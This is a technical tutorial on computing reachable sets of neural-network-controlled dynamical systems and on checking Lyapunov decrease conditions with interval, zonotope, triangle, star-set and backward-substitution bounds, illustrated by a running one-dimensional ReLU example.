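# Reachable sets of neural-network dynamics and their use in checking that a Lyapunov function decreases

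## Neural-network dynamics, reachable sets and the decrease condition

A dynamical system is a rule that gives the future states of something from its present state. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as the angle and angular speed of a pendulum. In discrete time the system moves in steps, and a function f gives the next state from the current one, written x⁺ = f(x). When a neural network computes all or part of f, it becomes harder to determine which states the system can reach from a given starting set and whether it settles at its resting point. Reachability analysis deals with the first question and stability analysis with the second. The two overlap in practice because software that checks stability often relies on the same bounds on f that reachability analysis needs.

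A network can enter f in two ways. Engineers may fit a network to recorded data and use it as a model of a plant, the machine or process under control. Alternatively, the plant has known equations and a network is its controller. The network ψ then maps the state x to a control input u = ψ(x), the plant moves to g(x, u), and the closed loop is x⁺ = g(x, ψ(x)). Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, studied the second case for plants with polynomial equations. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, added a bounded disturbance, so each state has a set of possible successors instead of exactly one.

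### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

The most common building block of these networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017), a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU to each entry of the result. If an entry is positive, its neuron is on and outputs that entry unchanged. Otherwise the neuron is off and outputs zero.

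Suppose we fix which neurons are on and which are off. Each ReLU then multiplies its input by 1 or by 0, so the first layer computes P₁(W₁x + b₁), where W₁ and b₁ are the weights and biases and P₁ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on. This is an affine function of x, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Each later layer also computes an affine function of x, so the network's output is affine in x. The states that produce the chosen pattern are those at which every "on" neuron has an input of at least zero and every "off" neuron has an input of at most zero. These conditions are linear inequalities in x, so together they define a polyhedron, called the activation region of that pattern. A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so it is piecewise affine, meaning affine on each of finitely many polyhedra. It is also continuous because max(0, z) is.

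The same holds for a closed loop if the plant is affine in the state and the input. The loop can be rewritten as one larger ReLU network, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) lets a layer carry the state through unchanged. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) treats piecewise-linear closed loops and ReLU networks as equivalent, and the method in *Hyperlyve* (2026) lists the affine regions of a network and checks the stability conditions across them. The property fails if the plant's equations contain a sine or a product of states. Verification software must then first enclose the plant's nonlinearity, which Akinwande and colleagues do with unions of polyhedra built over a triangulated set of points.

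A one-dimensional network is enough to show most of the difficulties that come up later:

f(x) = −0.4·ReLU(x) − 0.8·ReLU(−x).

The network has two hidden neurons, with inputs x and −x. Of the four on/off patterns, "both on" never occurs and "both off" occurs only at x = 0, which leaves two pieces, f(x) = −0.4x for positive x and f(x) = 0.8x for negative x. A positive state crosses the origin and lands at 0.4 times its previous distance from it, while a negative state stays negative and moves to 0.8 times its previous distance.

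### Images, reachable sets and enclosures

The image f(X) of a set X is the set of all states that one step can produce from states in X. Applying f repeatedly to a starting set X₀ gives the reachable sets R₀ = X₀, R₁ = f(R₀), R₂ = f(R₁) and so on, where Rₖ is the set of states the system can be in after k steps. In the example, the image of [−1, 1] is [−0.8, 0], and the reachable set after k steps is [−0.8ᵏ, 0].

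In more than one dimension, the exact sets soon become hard to work with. For example, applying ReLU to both coordinates of every point on the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) gives an L-shaped figure along the two axes, which is not convex, although the segment is. Xiang and colleagues showed that the image of a polyhedron under a ReLU layer of n neurons is in general a union of up to 2ⁿ polyhedra. Most methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the true image and usually contains other points as well.

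The enclosure must contain every reachable state, even if it also contains unreachable ones. In the example, no state in [−1, 1] has a successor below −0.9. The enclosure [−0.85, 0] proves this because it contains the whole image and none of its points is below −0.9. A set that misses part of the image cannot prove the claim. Simulating the states 0, 0.5 and 1 gives the successors 0, −0.2 and −0.4, which might suggest that the lowest possible value is −0.4, when it is −0.8. An enclosure that is too large can make a check fail even though the claim is true. The interval [−1, 0] is also a valid enclosure, but it does not prove the claim because it contains −0.95, which no state in [−1, 1] reaches.

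A sound method never certifies a false claim, and a complete method proves or disproves every claim, given enough time. A single pass with an over-approximation is sound but incomplete, whereas an exact image, when it is feasible to compute, can prove or disprove a claim. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the more precise reachability methods scale poorly, and the leading tools trade precision against size.

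Reachability software normally works over a fixed number of steps, partly because no algorithm can solve the general reachability problem correctly in every case. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that the problem is undecidable for ReLU controllers, even with a trivial plant, integer weights and a single starting state. Networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are enough for this result. Stability concerns all future steps, so computing Rₖ for a fixed number of steps does not by itself establish it.

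### The Lyapunov conditions

An equilibrium is a state that f maps to itself. We can shift coordinates to place it at the origin, so that f(0) = 0. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the standard definitions. The origin is stable if, for any chosen distance, trajectories that start close enough to the origin stay within that distance of it. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the system converges to the origin.

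A Lyapunov function replaces the infinite future with a condition on one step. It is a continuous function V, something like an energy, with V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state, and

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 in the region of interest.

This last inequality is the decrease condition. The margin at x is V(x) − V(f(x)), the amount by which V falls. A sublevel set of V is the set of states where V is at most some number c.

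The discrete-time theorem requires f to be continuous and V to be continuous on a region D with the origin in its interior. Let Ω be the set of states in D with V(x) ≤ c. If Ω is closed and bounded, f maps Ω into D, and the three conditions hold on Ω, then every trajectory that starts in Ω stays in Ω and converges to the origin, and the origin is asymptotically stable.

If a state is in Ω, its successor lies in D and has a value of V that is no higher, so the successor is also in Ω. By induction, the whole trajectory stays in Ω. Along the trajectory V never increases and is bounded below by zero, so it converges to a limit L ≥ 0. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay in the part of Ω where V ≥ L, which is closed and bounded and excludes the origin. The margin is continuous and positive on that set, so it has a minimum γ > 0 there. V would then decrease by at least γ at every step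 and eventually fall below L, a contradiction. Hence V tends to zero, and since V is zero only at the origin, the state converges to the origin. Stability follows because, by the same argument, trajectories that start in a small sublevel set around the origin stay in it.

The requirement that f map Ω into D is easy to miss. Bof and colleagues take the part of a sublevel set that lies inside a ball and infer from the decrease in V alone that trajectories never leave it. But a discrete-time state could jump out of the ball to another region where V is also small. Their conclusion about asymptotic stability still holds, because f is continuous and moves states near the origin only a little. However, a particular sublevel set is proven to lie in the region of attraction only if such jumps have been ruled out.

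In continuous time, a differential equation ẋ = f(x) replaces the step rule, and the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 away from the equilibrium. Goubault and Putot use this form in *Reachability and stability analysis of controlled and hybrid systems*.

The theorem is useful because it doesn't require following a trajectory. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) state it in terms of safe sets. If the decrease condition holds throughout a sublevel set, that set is part of the region of attraction. They also point out that a quadratic V has ellipsoidal sublevel sets, so if the true region of attraction has another shape, the largest ellipsoid that fits inside may miss much of it. Korda requires a stronger decrease, of at least ‖x‖² at every state. Summing these decreases shows that the sum of ‖x‖² along any trajectory is at most the starting value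 of V, so the states must tend to zero.

A system that converges exponentially fast always has a Lyapunov function. Bof and colleagues construct one, V, by summing the squared distances from the origin of the current state and the next N − 1 states, with N large enough. They assume that f is differentiable, but their proof that V decreases doesn't use derivatives, so it also applies to ReLU networks. The construction is of little practical help because V contains N − 1 nested copies of the network.

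For the running example, the candidate is V(x) = |x|. For positive x, V falls from x to 0.4x, a margin of 0.6x. For negative x, it falls from |x| to 0.8|x|, a margin of 0.2|x|. The decrease condition holds on the whole line, and every state converges to the origin. The margin shrinks to zero as x approaches the origin, so a method whose error does not also shrink may fail to verify the decrease there.

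### Why a check on sampled states is not a proof

The simplest way to test the decrease condition is to pick many states and compute V(f(x)) − V(x) at each. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry uses sampling widely because it scales, and that it cannot give a formal guarantee. What goes wrong is easy to see in the example. Add three neurons to f:

h(x) = f(x) − 5·[ReLU(−x − 0.51) − 2·ReLU(−x − 0.55) + ReLU(−x − 0.59)].

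The bracketed term is a small tent function that is zero outside the interval from −0.59 to −0.51. Suppose we sample the states from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, leaving out the origin. None of the twenty samples lies in that interval, so h agrees with f at all of them and V decreases at each one. But h(−0.55) = −0.64, so V rises from 0.55 to 0.64 there. The system also has a second equilibrium, because h(−0.53125) = −0.53125, and a trajectory that starts at that state stays there.

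Samples can support a proof if we can bound how much V(f(x)) − V(x) varies between them, and Richards and colleagues describe the standard way to use such a bound. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of this change in V, meaning a bound on how fast it varies per unit of distance, and let every state lie within τ of a sample. If the margin exceeds Lτ at every sample, it is positive everywhere. For the original f, L = 0.6 and τ = 0.05, so the samples need a margin above 0.03. All of them pass except the one at −0.1, where the margin is 0.02, and the check proves decrease on [−1, −0.15] and on [0.05, 1]. For h, L rises to 5.2 and the required margin to 0.26. No sample at a negative state has a margin that large, so the check correctly does not certify the faulty system. However, the proof now depends on L, and a trustworthy L is itself a sound bound on the network over a whole set of states.

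### Why one tests a candidate instead of deciding stability

No program can take an arbitrary network, without a supplied V, and decide whether the system is stable. This holds even for the simple systems x⁺ = σ(Ax), where A is a square matrix of rational numbers and σ clips each coordinate to the interval [−1, 1]. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) proved in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* that no algorithm can decide, for every such A, whether the system is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that the origin is asymptotically stable and attracts every starting state. It is also undecidable whether every trajectory converges to the origin, whether every trajectory reaches the origin exactly at some time, and whether some fixed number of steps sends all states there.

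Their proof makes the dynamics simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The digits of two numbers store the machine's tape, and each instruction becomes an affine map on a small box of states. Deciding stability would amount to deciding whether a machine halts from every possible configuration, and Hooper showed in 1966 that no algorithm can do this.

Korda observed that the clipping function σ(z) equals ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1, so x⁺ = σ(Ax) is itself a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Global asymptotic stability is therefore also undecidable for a linear plant with a ReLU controller. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) extends the result to linear model predictive control, in which the controller solves a small planning problem at every step. The earlier theorems did not cover these loops, which form a special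 subclass of piecewise affine systems.

Stability close to the origin is still decidable for x⁺ = σ(Ax), because nothing clips there and it is enough to check that all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below one. For continuous piecewise affine systems, global stability is decidable in dimension one and undecidable in dimension three; the 2001 paper left dimension two open. Blondel and colleagues also give a procedure, which they credit to Eduardo Sontag, that uses reachable sets to prove the stability of every stable saturated system. It checks the eigenvalues of A, then computes the image of the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, the image of that image and so on, and stops once an image lies strictly inside the box. From then on no coordinate clips, and the system follows the stable linear rule x⁺ = Ax. The procedure never stops on an unstable system, and a corollary in the same paper implies that no computable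 function of n bounds how many images a stable system may need.

Verification software therefore checks only whether a given V decreases in one step from every state in a given bounded region, except the origin. If f and V are both ReLU networks, the region splits into finitely many pieces on which f, V(x) and V(f(x)) are all affine, so the question is decidable, though it can take a lot of computation in the worst case. Korda instead uses convex optimisation to search for a polynomial V. A solution proves stability, but the system may still be stable if the program has none.

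The failure of a candidate also does not show that the system is unstable. In the running example, suppose W(x) = ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) replaces |x|. W is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, but when the state moves from 1 to −0.4, W rises from 1 to 1.2. The check correctly rejects W, although every trajectory of the system converges to the origin.

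## Bounding the output of one ReLU layer

Software usually bounds a network over a set of states one layer at a time. Each layer's affine step computes z = Wx + b from its input x, and its ReLU step computes y = max(0, z) in each coordinate. Given a set that contains every possible x, the software must return a set that contains every possible y. The accuracy of the result depends on the shape used to represent the set and on how the software handles neurons whose z can have either sign.

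### The affine step

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each coordinate its own interval. Let c be the centre of the box and r the vector of its radii, so that coordinate j ranges over [cⱼ − rⱼ, cⱼ + rⱼ]. Coordinate i of z then equals its value at the centre plus the sum of Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − cⱼ) over j. The sum is largest when every xⱼ sits at the end of its interval that matches the sign of Wᵢⱼ, and its value there is the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. The smallest box around the image therefore has

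centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of W.

Each interval is exact, but the box they form usually isn't. In the running example, the network first computes z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. For x in [−1, 2], the centre is 0.5 and the radius is 1.5, so the rule gives the box [−1, 2] × [−2, 1]. The true pairs all lie on the segment z₂ = −z₁, but the box also contains (2, 1), which would require x to be both 2 and −1.

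A zonotope preserves the connection between the coordinates. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of points c + Gβ, where c is the centre, the columns of the matrix G are the generators, and each entry of β ranges over [−1, 1]. The affine map x ↦ Wx + b sends this set exactly to the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. Coordinate i of a zonotope ranges over an interval with centre cᵢ and radius equal to the sum of the absolute values in row i of G. In the example, x = 0.5 + 1.5β gives z = (0.5 + 1.5β, −0.5 − 1.5β), which is exactly the segment.

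A network with two inputs shows how much a box can lose. Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, use a layer with outputs y₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), where both inputs range over [0, 2]. The next affine step forms p = −y₁ + y₃ − 0.5 and q = y₁ − y₂ + 0.5. Boxes give [−5, 2.5] for p, whose exact range is [−3.5, 0.5]. The upper end 2.5 combines the largest y₃, which is 3.5, with the smallest y₁, which is 0.5. But y₃ reaches 3.5 only at x = (2, 2), where y₁ is 4.5. For q, boxes give [0, 5] and the exact range is [1, 5]. (The paper prints [1, 2] for the latter, but its own evaluation of the network at (1, 1) gives 3.)

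### Stable and unstable neurons

Suppose we know that a neuron's input z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on for every state in the set and y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is off for every state and y = 0. Both rules are affine, so a zonotope represents the output exactly, with the neuron's row of the generator matrix either unchanged or set to zero. A neuron of either kind is called stable, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that it needs no relaxation.

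A neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u. The ReLU bends at zero, so no single affine function matches it over this interval. With zonotopes, a layer therefore loses accuracy only at its unstable neurons. A box can lose accuracy even when every neuron is stable, because the affine step discards the dependencies between coordinates.

Whether a neuron is stable depends on the set of states. On [0.5, 2], both neurons of the running example are stable and every zonotope calculation gives f(x) = −0.4x exactly, whereas on [−1, 2] both are unstable. Any valid bounds l and u keep the result sound, but loose ones can make a stable neuron look unstable, and they enlarge the enclosure of an unstable one.

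### Box, triangle and band

For an unstable neuron, the pairs (z, y) form two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). A relaxation is a simpler region of the (z, y) plane that contains both segments.

The box relaxation only requires y to lie in [0, u]. This is the exact range of y, but the relaxation allows any output in [0, u] to be paired with any input z in [l, u].

The triangle relaxation restores much of that link. ReLU is convex, so its graph lies on or below the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with the two lines of the graph itself this gives

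y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The region is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, since any such set must contain the three corners. Its error is greatest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the region allows values up to −ul/(u − l), which is 2/3 for l = −1 and u = 2. Halving both l and u halves this error.

A zonotope cannot hold a triangle because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre. It holds a band between two parallel lines instead. Let λ be the slope of the band and consider how far ReLU(z) rises above λz. For negative z the difference is −λz, which grows from 0 at the origin to −λl at z = l. For positive z it is (1 − λ)z, which grows from 0 to (1 − λ)u. The band must be tall enough for the larger of these two values. As λ increases, −λl grows and (1 − λ)u shrinks, so the band is thinnest when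 they are equal. This gives

λ = u/(u − l), with ReLU(z) between λz and λz − ul/(u − l).

Writing μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) for half the height of the band, we get

y = λz + μ + με, with ε in [−1, 1].

For each unstable neuron, software therefore multiplies the neuron's row by λ, adds μ to its centre, and appends one generator of length μ that affects only that neuron. The band's area is −ul, which is twice the triangle's and u² less than the box's area of u(u − l). But the band includes negative values of y, which ReLU never returns. Its lowest output is λl, which is −2/3 for l = −1 and u = 2. So the band gives a wider range for y alone than the box does, despite its smaller area.

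### Linear bounds and the free lower slope

Some methods keep two affine functions of the input for each neuron, one below its output and one above, instead of storing a set. The chord is the natural upper function. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower function, because αz ≤ z = ReLU(z) when z ≥ 0 and αz ≤ 0 = ReLU(z) when z < 0. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives the same range of slopes for ReLU and the range [−1, 1] for lower bounds on the absolute value.

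The triangle contains both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, while a linear bound has to settle for one line. The usual way to choose it is by area. The region between the chord and the line αz has area

(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2,

which decreases with α if u exceeds |l| and increases if |l| exceeds u. The smallest region therefore has α = 1 in the first situation and α = 0 in the second, which gives the common rule: slope 1 if u ≥ |l|, otherwise slope 0.

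To find an upper bound on a weighted sum of neurons, the software replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. Each bound is an affine function of the input, and its extreme values on a box follow from the centre-and-radius rule. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes this substitution using diagonal matrices that hold the chosen slopes.

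### Star sets

A star set can represent the triangle. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, define a star set by a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. It consists of the points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which the inequalities are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1, and every bounded convex polyhedron is a star set.

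An affine map changes only the centre and basis vectors, so it is as simple as for a zonotope. Cutting the set with a linear inequality only adds a row to C. *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Masara, 2023) gives an example that starts from the rectangle [−1, 4] × [−3, 1], with −2 ≤ α₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The example rotates the rectangle by 45 degrees, shifts it, and keeps only the points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. This cut adds the single inequality 1.414α₁ ≤ 2.586, which removes one end of the rotated rectangle.

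For each unstable neuron, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, introduce a new coefficient for the neuron's output y and add the three triangle inequalities to the constraints. They set the neuron's old row to zero and add a basis vector that puts the new coefficient in its place. Each unstable neuron therefore adds one variable and three inequalities. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) represents the same triangle with a constrained zonotope, which is a zonotope with linear conditions on β. This adds four variables and three equations per unstable neuron, which is consistent with one variable for the output and one slack variable for each inequality.

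Finding the range of a coordinate takes more computation for a star than for a zonotope. A zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values, while a star needs two linear programs, one for each end of the range. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear inequalities. Computing l and u for each neuron in the next layer as tightly as the star allows also takes two linear programs.

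### The running example on [−1, 2]

The running example is f(x) = −0.4y₁ − 0.8y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). On [−1, 0], f rises from −0.8 to 0, and on [0, 2] it falls from 0 to −0.8. The exact image of X = [−1, 2] is therefore [−0.8, 0].

Interval arithmetic gives y₁ ∈ [0, 2] and y₂ ∈ [0, 1]. Both weights are negative, so the lower bound on the output is −0.4·2 − 0.8·1 = −1.6, and the enclosure is [−1.6, 0]. This is twice as wide as the image because the lower bound uses the value of y₁ at x = 2 and the value of y₂ at x = −1.

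For linear bounds, the first neuron has l = −1 and u = 2, and the second has l = −2 and u = 1. The chords are y₁ ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 and y₂ ≤ (2 − x)/3. Because the weights are negative, the chords give the lower bound on f:

f(x) ≥ −0.8(x + 1)/3 − 0.8(2 − x)/3 = −0.8.

The terms in x cancel, and the bound is exact. The upper bound on f comes from the lower lines y₁ ≥ α₁x and y₂ ≥ −α₂x:

f(x) ≤ (0.8α₂ − 0.4α₁)x.

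The usual area rule sets α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0. This gives f(x) ≤ −0.4x, which reaches 0.4 at x = −1, so the enclosure is [−0.8, 0.4]. Setting both slopes to 0 gives an upper bound of 0, and the enclosure is then the exact image. Any pair with α₁ = 2α₂, such as 1 and 0.5, gives the same bound, while slopes of 0 and 1 give an upper bound of 1.6. The area rule sets each slope using only l and u, but the best slope depends on the weights −0.4 and −0.8.

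For the zonotope, write x = 0.5 + 1.5β. The first neuron has λ = 2/3 and the second has λ = 1/3, and μ is 1/3 for both. This gives

y₁ = 2/3 + β + ε₁/3,
y₂ = 1/6 − β/2 + ε₂/3.

In the output, −0.4y₁ contributes −0.4β and −0.8y₂ contributes +0.4β, so the dependence on x cancels. The remaining expression, −0.4 − 0.133ε₁ − 0.267ε₂, ranges over [−0.8, 0]. The zonotope is exact here, even though its enclosures of y₁ and y₂ both include negative values.

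The star also gives the exact image. The chords again give a minimum of −0.8. The maximum is 0, at y₁ = y₂ = 0, which the triangle inequalities allow only at x = 0.

### Why no cheap method is always best

The methods rank differently for other functions of the same state. The table compares them for four outputs on the same set X = [−1, 2]. The last output, ReLU(x) − x, needs a third neuron, ReLU(x + 1), which equals x + 1 throughout X and so makes x available to the output layer.

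| Output | Exact range | Box | Zonotope | Lines, usual slopes | Lines, lower slopes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | [−0.8, 0] | [−1.6, 0] | [−0.8, 0] | [−0.8, 0.4] | [−0.8, 0] |
| y₁ + y₂ = \|x\| | [0, 2] | [0, 3] | [−0.33, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y₁ − y₂ = x | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−1.67, 2.67] | [−2, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| y₁ − x | [0, 1] | [−2, 3] | [−0.67, 1] | [0, 1] | [−2, 1] |

Each of the four fast methods is exact on at least one output and loose on another. The zonotope is loosest at the upper end of the third output, where the band errors of y₁ and y₂ should cancel but instead add up because each neuron has its own ε. The usual slopes did badly on f, but they are the only fast choice that is exact for y₁ − x.

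Since the true range lies inside every sound enclosure, it also lies inside their intersection. For |x|, the box gives [0, 3] and the zonotope gives [−0.33, 2], so their intersection is [0, 2], which is exact. For the two-input layer of Tran, Musau and colleagues, the zonotope encloses q in [0.5, 5.25] and the box encloses it in [0, 5]. The intersection, [0.5, 5], is tighter than either but still wider than the exact range [1, 5]. For p, intersecting doesn't improve on the zonotope, because the zonotope's [−3.69, 0.75] lies entirely inside the box's [−5, 2.5]. Intersecting intervals means taking the larger lower end and the smaller upper end, which takes almost no computation beyond running both methods. Intersecting two zonotopes is harder because the result is generally not a zonotope, although a star can represent it.

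On a single layer, triangles with the same l and u never give looser bounds than any of these methods, because the triangle lies inside the box, the band and every region between the chord and a line αz. Linear programs over the triangles return the exact range in all four rows of the table, but they can return too wide a range for other outputs. For example, y₁ − y₂ − x is zero for every state, but the triangles allow y₁ = 2/3 and y₂ = 0 at x = 0, and the resulting range is [−2/3, 2/3]. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that relaxing each neuron separately drops the dependencies between neurons in the same layer. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that using the triangle for every unstable neuron tends to make reachable sets too large. Getting tighter bounds than the triangles give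 requires relaxing several neurons jointly or splitting an unstable neuron into its on and off cases.

### Where the relaxations come from

The triangle goes back to Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. He used interval arithmetic to obtain l and u for every neuron, wrote the three inequalities for each ReLU, and gave the resulting linear program to a solver that searched over on/off patterns. He also minimised and maximised each neuron's value under the linear program to get tighter l and u, and so smaller triangles. This step can be repeated. Later papers call the triangle the Planet relaxation, after his solver. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) extends it to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero.

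*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that the same triangle results from relaxing an exact encoding of ReLU, in which a variable δ is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The encoding requires y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ) and y ≤ uδ. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the smaller of the two upper limits on y is largest at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), where both limits equal the chord.

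The band comes from two lines of work in 2018. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which bounds each unstable neuron between two parallel lines. The other source is abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a computation on sets instead of single values. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied it to neural networks and already used zonotopes. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented DeepZ, which encloses each unstable neuron in the thinnest band. They describe DeepZ as more precise and more scalable than earlier verifiers because its approximations are tailored to neural networks. Its guarantees also account for floating-point rounding errors. Singh, Gehr, Püschel and Vechev (2019) then published DeepPoly, which keeps one lower and one upper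 linear bound for each neuron.

Star sets came from the study of linear systems without neural networks. Bak and Duggirala built their version for systems with up to about 10,000 dimensions. Earlier star sets could have no more basis vectors than the space has dimensions, but their version removed this limit to represent the effect of outside inputs. The triangle also requires removing it, because each unstable neuron adds a basis vector. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues brought star sets to ReLU networks in 2019 and tested them on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their triangle-based analysis proved many safety properties that DeepZ and DeepPoly did not.

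## Bounding a whole network

Most networks have several hidden layers, so software has to combine the bounds on single layers into a bound on the final output. One way is forward propagation, which starts with the set of input states and carries an enclosure from each layer to the next. Another is backward substitution, which starts at an output and rewrites it in terms of earlier layers until only the input remains.

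The running example needs a second hidden layer to show the difference. Let s = f(x) + 0.4 and let the output be

v = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |f(x) + 0.4|,

which is the distance between the next state and −0.4. The first hidden layer still computes y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). The affine step then gives s = 0.4 − 0.4y₁ − 0.8y₂, and the second hidden layer computes w₁ = ReLU(s) and w₂ = ReLU(−s). On X = [−1, 2], f ranges over [−0.8, 0], so s ranges over [−0.4, 0.4] and v over [0, 0.4].

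### Forward propagation

Interval propagation applies the centre-and-radius rule at each affine step and replaces negative endpoints with zero at each ReLU step. In the example, the previous section's interval [−1.6, 0] for f gives s ∈ [−1.2, 0.4], then w₁ ∈ [0, 0.4] and w₂ ∈ [0, 1.2], and finally v ∈ [0, 1.6]. The interval for v is four times as wide as the exact range because the interval for s is already too wide and the last step adds the largest w₁ to the largest w₂, although they occur at different values of s (0.4 and −1.2).

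Zonotopes follow the same loop, in which Kranzlmüller and colleagues alternate exact affine maps with enclosures of the activation steps. The error of the enclosing band enters as a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from another. For zonotopes this only requires writing the two generator matrices side by side. In the example, the previous section's zonotope for f gives s = −0.133ε₁ − 0.267ε₂, which has the exact range [−0.4, 0.4]. Both neurons of the second layer then have λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, so

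v = (0.5s + 0.1 + 0.1ε₃) + (−0.5s + 0.1 + 0.1ε₄) = 0.2 + 0.1ε₃ + 0.1ε₄.

The terms in s cancel, and the range of v is exactly [0, 0.4].

Each unstable neuron adds a generator, so the example starts with one and ends with five. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so a zonotope can reach 305 generators. Order reduction limits the number by replacing a group of generators with the smallest box around them, which needs at most one generator per coordinate. For example, the generators (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0) span a hexagon of area 0.16. The box around it has radii 0.3 and 0.2, so it needs only two generators, but its area is 0.24. The result is still sound because the box contains the hexagon, but the dependence between the two coordinates is lost.

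How much merging loosens the bound depends on which generators the software merges. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, tested classifiers with layers of 200 tanh neurons, each of which adds a generator because tanh is not affine on any interval. They measured the share of the input plane on which they could prove that small input changes leave the predicted label the same. Limiting the pool to 128 generators reduced that share by at most 1.3 percentage points, because the merged generators were tiny. Rotating the box to fit the merged generators better never helped, and on one overtrained network it reduced the share by up to 14 points.

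Star-set methods also work forward through the network. Constraints accumulate along the way, so the linear programs that bound a neuron in a late layer include the constraints from every unstable neuron before it. In the example, the star set gives the exact ranges of both s and v.

### Backward substitution

The standard algorithm for the backward direction is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly uses the same scheme. The network computes zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ and hₖ = ReLU(zₖ), with h₀ = x and output zₘ. To find an upper bound on a weighted sum of the outputs, CROWN keeps a row of coefficients a and a constant d, starting with the expression a·zₘ + d, where d = 0. It then repeats two steps for k = m, m − 1 and so on.

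1. At the affine step, it replaces a·zₖ + d by (aWₖ)·hₖ₋₁ + a·bₖ + d. This is an identity, so nothing is lost.
2. At the ReLU step, it looks at each neuron i of layer k − 1 and at its new coefficient cᵢ, which is entry i of aWₖ. If the neuron is always on, the coefficient stays. If it is always off, the coefficient becomes zero. If the neuron is unstable and cᵢ is positive, the chord replaces its output, so the coefficient becomes cᵢu/(u − l) and d increases by −cᵢul/(u − l). If the neuron is unstable and cᵢ is negative, the lower line αᵢz replaces its output, and the coefficient becomes cᵢαᵢ.

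Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so an upper bound on the sum needs a lower bound on each neuron with a negative coefficient. When the substitution reaches h₀ = x, the expression is an affine function of the input, and the centre-and-radius rule gives its maximum over a box. For a lower bound on the output, the software swaps the chord and the lower line.

A neuron's chord depends on its bounds l and u, so the software needs bounds on every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It gets them by treating each hidden neuron as an output of the shorter network that ends there. It starts with the first layer, whose bounds on a box are exact, and works through the layers in order, using the bounds already found. A loose bound in an early layer makes that layer's chords steeper or higher than necessary, and the error carries into every later bound.

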